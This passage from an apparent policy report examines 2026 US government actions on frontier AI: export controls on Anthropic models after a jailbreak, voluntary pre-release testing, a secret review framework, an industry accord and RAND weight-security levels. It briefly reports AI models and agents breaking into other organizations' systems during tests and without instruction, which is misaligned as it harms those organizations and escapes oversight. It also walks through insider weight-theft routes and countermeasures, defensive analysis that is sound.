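Anthropic might also have used the exception for published software, under which the EAR doesn't apply to software that is already widely available. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, but they couldn't download it, so it wasn't published in the way an open-weight model is. The exception is most useful against Commerce's theory that letting a customer query Fable releases the model to that customer. Under that theory, Anthropic had arguably released Fable to the general public on June 9. Commerce would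 have to explain why access counts as release under the controls but not under the exception. This argument doesn't apply to Mythos, which Anthropic had never offered to the public.

Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that the controlled technology is the model's answer rather than the model itself, which avoids most of these problems. The EAR defines technology to include information necessary for the "development" or "use" of controlled items, which include some cyberattack tools. If Fable gives a foreigner instructions for building such a tool, those instructions could be controlled technology, and the user has plainly received them.

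Almost nothing people ask a chatbot for fits this description. The theory might support a ban on certain answers, but Lutnick named the two models and did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein recognized this. The legal question therefore depends on the facts about the jailbreak, the subject on which the government has published the least.

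The government already uses its sanctions powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict some cloud services to Russia. According to Harvard Law Review, those powers would have been an even weaker legal basis for the order, because the Act protects the free flow of "informational materials," which might include a model's answers.

### An employee, a customer in Ohio and a customer in Paris

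The strength of Commerce's case depends on who is using the model. Suppose a French researcher works for Anthropic in San Francisco on a temporary visa and can open the files containing Mythos's weights. The weights are the technology itself, so giving her access is very likely a release, which the law would treat as an export to France. This is Commerce's strongest case, although it would still have to connect her to military intelligence in one of the listed countries. The withdrawn Diffusion Rule had waived the license requirement for employees like her, but Lutnick's order initially did not. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could lock out the people needed to fix the jailbreak. Commerce's case is much weaker for a colleague who only uses the model to write code and can't see the weights, since that colleague's position is closer to a customer's.

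Suppose an Indian engineer on a work visa in Columbus, Ohio, pays for Fable. Nothing leaves the country when she uses it from home, so Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule to restrict her access. But she receives no source code, and the law would let a company give her an ordinary program's object code. Unless one of Fable's answers contains controlled technology, Commerce has very little legal basis for applying the rule to her. The order would not have applied to her if she had a green card.

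The deemed-export rule does not apply to a customer in Paris because he is abroad. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic had sent something controlled to France. If the model runs on a server in Virginia, the weights stay there and only text is sent to France. Commerce could argue that some of this text is controlled technology, but it would be hard to argue in advance that all of it is. If Anthropic or a cloud company had put a copy of the weights on a server in France to serve him faster, that transfer would be an export in the ordinary sense. The order would then have a stronger legal basis as applied to the company that moved the weights, but the customer would still receive only answers.

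The order was legally strongest when applied to people with access to weights, but they were the smallest group it covered. In practice it affected customers like the last two far more.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, who are in the same legal position as the customer in Paris. Legion said it had lost its main development tool and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential," according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

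Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government, arguing that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order exceeded the government's powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

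*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion voluntarily dropped its case after Lutnick lifted the order, so no court ruled on it. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate, and when Legion sued, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and a long fight with the Commerce Department would not have helped. A future administration could send a similar letter without any ruling for or against it, and a quick settlement could keep that dispute from being decided in court too.

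### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic was already in court against another part of the government. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, after talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on March 3, a label the government had never before applied to an American business.

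The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each basis in a separate court. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on August 27. One of the laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that it did not apply to a supplier enforcing limits in its contract in good faith. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that she also found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, out of "a desire to make a public example."

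Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could exclude it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). That law covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. It had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but considered the motive irrelevant.

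One designation is permanently blocked and the other remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026). The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in defense work. The majority's reading is so broad that the Pentagon could probably call any frontier developer a supply chain risk, because they all train their models to refuse some requests.

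In March the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting its model too much, and the Commerce Department punished it in June for restricting a model too little. The two positions are compatible, since a government can want fewer limits for its own soldiers and more for the public. But both times officials used a security law in a dispute about which tasks a model should perform. The law used in March was written for compromised suppliers, and the one used in June was written for exports.

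### For and against the order

The best argument for the order is that it worked quickly. Within five hours of the letter's arrival, nobody could use either model. A public rule would have taken months, during which people could have exploited the jailbreak. The export lawyer Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls a fast and sweeping suspension "the conservative move," in which the government first stops the export and then works out whether the danger was real. A mistaken shutdown lasts days or weeks, whereas a hospital or bank can't undo a successful attack. Commerce also resolved the matter fairly quickly for a federal agency.

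The shutdown was cautious only if leaving the model on would have been riskier than turning it off, which depends on whether the model was more dangerous than what people could already use. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers lost little on June 12, but defenders lost their best tool for finding their own weaknesses. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened allies' cyber defenses, and Mythos's partners had been using the model to repair critical software.

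The government had not published a standard either. An official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, but nobody outside the government knew where that bar was or how officials measured it. Developers therefore could not check their models against it before launch, and Anthropic could not know which repair would be enough. If any bypass justifies a recall, every model could be recalled, since researchers can jailbreak all of them to some extent. The R Street Institute argues that arbitrary-looking rules encourage companies to game them, and that foreign governments will respond by looking for AI that Washington can't switch off.

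The harm to foreign staff could have lasted longer than the shutdown. American labs depend heavily on foreign researchers. If a letter can cut them off from their own employer's work on a Friday evening, London and Paris become more attractive places to work, and the United States loses some of the talent behind its lead.

The public record doesn't prove that the government singled out Anthropic, but without a published standard the government can't easily disprove it. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. The government sent no such letter about GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws. But the complaint came from one of Anthropic's own investors, and later in June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Sacks denied that the order was connected to earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).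 Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the Pentagon, not Commerce. Other companies may still see the order as a warning, and one person familiar with the matter predicted to Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House."

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay days before the letter. His conditions were that outside assessors found the risks unacceptable and that the law protected companies against political favoritism. On June 2, Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI that ruled out mandatory licensing, so when officials wanted to stop Fable ten days later, they had to use export controls, which were meant for something else.

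## Executive Order 14409 and voluntary testing before release

When Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic, the government already had a gentler way to examine new models. CAISI, which is part of his department, had been testing them under voluntary agreements since 2024. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on June 2, also told the security agencies to build a larger voluntary system.

### CAISI's agreements

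In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, its researchers would also study how to measure and reduce the models' risks, and work with their British counterparts to suggest safety improvements.

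Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on national security testing in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, and CAISI can test models in classified facilities.

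Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none. A tester who asks the ordinary version to write malware may learn only that it refuses, but the government also wants to know what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal.

CAISI has no power to delay a release if it finds something alarming. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests or cover every frontier developer. Meta was not among the companies that joined in May. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the labs saw working with the government as a way to avoid "more draconian steps."

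### From 90 days to 30

One draft of the executive order asked labs to share their most capable models with the government at least 90 days before public release, and to give some operators of critical infrastructure access too, according to Machine Herald (2026), which relayed reporting by Axios. Officials don't seem to have publicly explained the 90-day figure. They probably wanted to give defenders a head start, since a bank can use a powerful model to find its own weaknesses but then needs time to repair them.

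Ninety days is a large part of a model's commercial life for a lab that replaces its best model every few months. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reported that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted 14 days instead. Tech Jacks Solutions called the 90-day review mandatory and Machine Herald called it voluntary, so it is unclear whether the draft would have required it.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had opposed the draft, backed the revised text once it had a shorter review period, according to longform.social.

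### One model's path through the process

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days to design the process. Suppose an American lab has trained a closed model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and a version is ready for testing on March 1.

A lab can start by asking the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model." Asking is voluntary, and the order doesn't let officials demand the model if the lab doesn't ask.

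If the lab does ask, the government measures the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, which the NSA, the Treasury and CISA are jointly responsible for developing. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered after consulting the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate," so the lab may not learn how its model scored. The benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

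Once the NSA director has designated the model, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period ends when the lab plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. If the government gets the model on March 1 and uses the full period, the partners get it on March 31 and the public gets it later. Trump set no limit on how long the partners could have the model to themselves, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days.

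The lab and the government choose the partners together. The purpose is to strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to AI tools, including covered models where appropriate. But he set no criteria for partners. This could cause trouble, judging by the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over roughly 50 organizations that the company had added to its own list for Mythos.

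Then the lab releases the model to the public. The process sets no passing score and does not require an official to approve the release. If the testers find something alarming on the 29th day, they can try to persuade the lab to wait, but the order gives them no power to delay the release.

In section 3(c), Trump specified that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents agencies from basing a licensing system on that part of the order, but Trump also preserved their powers under other laws. Lutnick could therefore restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without violating the order's text, even if his letter conflicted with its spirit. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a lab can't sue on the ground that officials have made the voluntary process compulsory.

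### Guarding the government's copy

A thief might steal a model from the government during the review, so Trump made the government's access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" rules, along with limits on use and disclosure. He left the details to the agencies. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework they wrote limits which employees can access a model and requires high-security storage and detailed logs of who opens it.

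These are sensible precautions, and a lab needs much the same ones against its own insiders. The storage rules suggest that agencies will sometimes hold a copy of the model and not just query it on the developer's servers. Each extra copy gives a thief another target. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. If testers receive a version without safeguards, as CAISI often does, a thief who stole it would not have to remove them.

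Trump put no such requirements on the developers. A lab could take part in every step of the process while leaving its own copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. The model could then remain exposed at the lab during and after the 30 days in which the government carefully protected it. The arrangement makes more sense as a bargain than as a plan to prevent theft. The government wanted access it could not compel, so it had to reassure the labs that it would protect their property. Asking them to tighten their own security would have made the offer less attractive.

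National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on June 5, is more relevant to theft than the executive order. It directs the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include sharing information, testing defenses together and providing technical support. Such help could greatly benefit a lab that wants to know which foreign intelligence service is targeting it, but the memorandum does not set a minimum security standard.

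### The clearinghouse

The order also created Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. Trump put the Treasury in charge, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and made participation voluntary.

The clearinghouse's first job is to coordinate the search for software flaws. Without coordination, several companies may use their best models to scan the same widely used program and send its maintainers separate reports of the same flaw, while nobody checks another program that matters just as much. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which ones to fix first, and help distribute the patches. Confirmation matters because mistaken reports waste maintainers' limited time.

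The clearinghouse can help lab security indirectly, since labs run much of the same software as everyone else. But a central list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would also be extremely useful to an attacker, so the clearinghouse itself needs good security. It may not have much money for this. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

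### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

Voluntary review faced its first big test before the agencies had finished designing it. OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

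OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to about 20 companies. It had known that it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman had told employees in a memo that the government would do so, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported. In its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. It called the limited preview a "short-term step" and objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders.

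In OpenAI's own tests, the most powerful version, Sol, found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. It added that benchmarks can't capture every way of using a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in phases.

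CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the limited launch. A White House official denied that the administration had given approval, saying in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

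### Was it voluntary?

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No law required OpenAI to accept the limits, and it had been working with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown. Google also gave the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, in July. A company may cooperate because it finds the tests useful or because it doesn't want criminals using its product.

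But OpenAI received the request two weeks after the Commerce Department forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models within hours, and officials were comparing GPT-5.6 to one of those models. OpenAI must have considered that it might get a letter of its own if it refused. The government can also apply pressure less openly, through federal contracts, research funding, classified work and access to critical infrastructure programs, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. A source familiar with the later framework said it relied on companies that wanted to be in the government's "good graces," according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

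The best evidence would be a frontier developer that refused and suffered no consequences, but no such case seems to be public. Without one, the White House's statement that permission isn't necessary is true of the law, but a company can learn little from it about what would happen if it released a model without permission. A lab with a model that officials consider as dangerous as Mythos probably couldn't realistically have refused in June, though a lab with a weaker model has much less to fear.

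Adam Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in the full title of his Lawfare article, Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions*. The term fits the GPT-5.6 case well, since officials approved individual customers as well as the release. But the informal system is worse for a company than a real license in one respect. An agency that denies a license usually has to give reasons, and the applicant can appeal, whereas a company that agrees to an official's request has no decision to appeal.

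### The framework nobody could photograph

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials reviewed the framework with a larger group of companies that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House also barred attendees from scanning or photographing the document, so the companies that were supposed to follow it had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

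According to people briefed on the meetings, a covered model is a closed one that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." One source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean." The NSA's classified benchmark may contain a more precise threshold, but that doesn't help a lab work out in advance whether its next model will qualify.

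Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the tests more realistic, since a model can change a lot late in training, but leaves less time to fix a serious problem. The labs wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare how different versions perform with different users, without government interference. The White House accepted this, according to Politico reporting cited by Campus Technology. The framework has no procedure for companies to report incidents to the public, although the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks before.

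The framework leaves out open models, so a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which would also make it impossible to protect them from theft. A lab that charges for its best model is unlikely to do this to save 30 days, but the gap will matter more as open models get better at hacking. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3, whose developers have no reason to volunteer.

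### Criticism of the secrecy, and a defense

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish its AI model evaluation framework "baffling" and argued that a technology this important needs public and mandatory rules (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made the same complaint in a letter to Trump on September 9, together with 27 other organizations ranging from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity (ARI, 2026). The groups accepted that the government might have to withhold some passages for security reasons, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the standards and how the process works. They also worried that a framework known only to the largest companies would help those companies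 entrench their position. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller labs had complained about this in August, and that critics warned the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small lab that doesn't know the rules can't prepare for them, and its investors can't estimate how long a review might delay its product.

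Five Democratic senators had asked for more specific information in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated August 3. They wanted to know which officials decide, how a company can appeal, and how the government distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model and suggest that export controls could follow if it doesn't.

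The senators argued that unpredictable rules push customers toward Chinese models. They noted that a blacklisted Chinese lab's stock roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic, and that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American ones kept refusing to help. Both examples are weak evidence, because stock prices move for many reasons and the refusals have more to do with strict safeguards than with secret rules, though the senators suggested that labs were making their models too cautious because they didn't know what the government would accept. The basic worry is still reasonable, since a hospital in Canada that lost Fable for nineteen days has a good reason to keep an alternative ready.

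Semafor partly defended the secrecy. It said the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of what models can do, which any government would want to keep private because it is valuable for both attack and defense. It also said the government isn't hiding a proven method of certifying models as safe, because nobody has one yet. Campus Technology adds that detailed hacking benchmarks could show criminals how to evaluate and improve their own tools. Secret test questions are also harder to cheat on, which answers one of the complaints in Gladstone's report.

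These are good reasons to classify the benchmark, but they don't explain why the White House also had to hide the definition of a covered model, the handling rules, the criteria for partners and the way to dispute a decision. The government could have published most of the framework without revealing any hacking tasks, much as the rules for a driving test are public even though candidates don't see the questions beforehand.

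The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote about it. The senators who sent the August letter could not force the administration to answer. But Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

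### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

Mingyan Liu proposed two fixes in October, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She mainly objected that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a given model meets it, so nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake.

She proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers work mainly for the government under long-term contracts and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision.

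The research centers would be more independent of the labs than of the government. Several of them get much of their income from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The centers might well catch a technical error in the benchmark, but they would be in an awkward position if they thought the NSA was treating one company unfairly.

She also proposed that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organization performs. This would cost little and would not require revealing anything about the benchmark. It might also have prevented some of the trouble over Anthropic's South Korean partner, because Anthropic would have known beforehand whether a foreign telecommunications firm qualified.

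### The White House Accord

On September 29 the White House turned from testing models itself to asking companies to supervise themselves. Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

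- Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, including for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from breaking into systems.
- Have an internal team check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and oversee repairs.

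The four commitments concern model safety much more than lab security. They follow a series of incidents in which the companies' models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. A company could meet all four without better protecting its weights from theft, although an auditor would presumably report weights left on an open server.

The Accord has no penalties, and it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing," according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, argues that the companies promised little, since frontier labs already have safety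 teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. It adds that several signatories had asked for binding federal rules that same month, and suggests that they may be writing the first draft of a future law that smaller rivals will find expensive to obey. The signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

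The Accord may still have some legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including companies that didn't sign. If a model causes damage in 2027 and its developer never hired an auditor, a plaintiff's lawyer can point out that six competitors or suppliers thought an auditor was necessary.

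The White House has since added some dates. On October 4 Trump announced a task force that would report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Task force members met the signatories' representatives on December 3. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by January 31. These deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and may not rehire one that writes a harsh report.

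## Written security standards: RAND's Security Level 3 and defense contract rules

The auditors that the Accord's signatories have agreed to hire will need a security standard to check the companies against, because a promise of "strict access controls" is too vague to test. A standard breaks that promise into specific measures, usually called controls. One control might require the lab to keep a list of everyone who can read its weights, review the list every month, and remove people on the day they leave. An auditor can ask for the list and compare it with the payroll.

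A good standard also specifies which kinds of attacker a lab should be able to stop. Every defense fails against some attackers, so without this a lab can't tell when it has done enough.

### Five levels, five attackers

The scale that most people in the field use comes from Nevo and colleagues, whose 2024 report for RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorted attackers into five classes and set a security level for each:

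| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
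| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier labs. They listed the ways someone could steal weights, keeping only methods that they found in a real attack or that enough of the experts vouched for. The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. In an example from the summary of RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that a lab's models run on, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

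These numbers are rough averages of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Nobody can directly test whether a lab has reached SL5, because that would require hiring a thousand state hackers for several years. A statement that a lab is "at SL3" is therefore a judgment about which attackers would fail to get in, and it matters a lot who makes that judgment.

The table also describes attackers as they were in 2024. A criminal with good AI agents can now do some of the work of those ten professionals, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that agents can get into a company without anyone telling them to. The definition of SL3 hasn't changed, but more people can now mount an attack of that size, and for less money, so a lab that doesn't improve its defenses becomes less secure each year.

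### RAND's 262 controls

RAND presented the 2024 benchmarks as guidelines rather than requirements. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, is much closer to something an auditor could use. It lists 262 controls for protecting model weights against organized cybercrime and insiders.

RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalog from which federal agencies choose protections for their own computer systems. The catalog has more than a thousand entries, counting optional enhancements, and RAND selected from them based on 31 attack methods that it considers highly feasible. The longer 2024 list also included attacks that security teams can do little about, such as a military takeover.

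The 262 controls are fewer than the 287 in NIST's standard selection for federal systems of moderate sensitivity, which many ordinary government offices have to meet. Auditors and government contractors already know the terms in NIST's catalog, so a lab that uses it can hire people who have done this kind of work before.

RAND estimates that a lab can phase in the controls within six to 12 months. Its similar estimate from 2024 gives some reason to doubt this. RAND named seven urgent measures then, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access, and thought that labs could carry out all of them within a year. Few labs had carried them out at the time. If the press reports from December 2026 are right, two of the leading labs still hadn't fully reached SL3 two and a half years later. The work may be harder than RAND thinks, but it seems more likely that the labs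 have had other priorities, since most of the controls are ordinary practice in other industries.

RAND started the study on its own initiative and paid for it from its income and philanthropic gifts. No lab has to follow it.

### An employee who tries to copy the weights

Suppose an engineer at a lab decides to take a model's two terabytes of weights to her next employer. She has a badge, a password and a portable drive. RAND's 2024 priorities and its separate list of controls for AI systems give a good idea of what should hinder her.

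An attacker who wants to steal a model's weights first has to find a copy. A careless lab keeps copies on research clusters, test servers and backup disks, and the attacker needs only the worst-guarded one. RAND therefore recommends that labs move every copy onto a small number of monitored systems. This prevents the easiest thefts and makes the other controls cheaper, because there are fewer places to watch.

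The lab should encrypt the model weights and grant access according to each employee's role. Someone who works on billing would get nothing, or at most a file she can't decrypt. This prevents most employees from opening the weights, but not those whose jobs involve the model.

Nevo and colleagues point out that most work with a model doesn't require reading all of its weights. An employee trying to make the model run faster, for example, can use an interface that lets her send inputs, run approved experiments and see the results without giving her files she could copy. This is probably the most effective of these measures against a trusted insider, because it gives them nearly the same access as a customer. It also makes work harder for researchers who study a model's internal workings and need to look at the weights.

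A server administrator could bypass the interface and read the weights from a machine's memory. Confidential computing makes this much harder by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected part of the processor that the administrator can't read.

If she gets past all of this, she still has to move two terabytes. That takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, or 200 days if the lab limits traffic leaving the cluster to ten gigabytes a day. In either case, an alarm on unusual transfers has a good chance of catching her, but only if somebody responds to it. The same alarm might well have missed Linwei Ding at Google, because a thousand documents are small enough to look like ordinary work.

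A program for spotting insider threats is more useful against someone like Ding. Either his undisclosed work for start-ups or the intern's use of his identification card would have justified a closer look at his uploads.

These controls depend on dividing duties among employees. If the engineer also manages the logs, she can delete the record of what she did, so someone else has to manage them, though two employees who conspire can still defeat that arrangement. RAND also recommends hiring outsiders to attempt a theft, to test whether the controls work in practice.

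None of these measures protects copies that the lab has given to someone else. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, and neither leak required a break-in. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with approved researchers, and an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a Mistral model in 2024. Labs now have copies of their weights at cloud companies, and government testers may also receive copies, so a lab can meet every SL3 control in its own building and still lose the model somewhere else.

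### What SL4 and SL5 would add

RAND designed SL3 to stop organized criminals and insiders, not the strongest state agencies. A lab that meets all 262 controls could still lose its weights to Chinese or Russian intelligence. A foreign service can also recruit an employee and give her tools and advice she couldn't have found herself, making her much harder to stop than an engineer acting alone with a portable drive.

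The upper levels depend heavily on isolation. A lab could protect a model very well by disconnecting it from the internet, but customers expect to use it at all hours, and the lab's researchers change its code every day.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same scale to research secrets. At the third level, a lab formally classifies its research, limits each person's knowledge of it to what their work requires, and checks its suppliers. At the fourth and fifth levels, it might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting of staff, separate supply chains, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. RAND thinks some of this could take years and require the government's help. Many AI researchers are used to working from a laptop and discussing their work with friends at other labs, and some would presumably change jobs rather than accept these restrictions.

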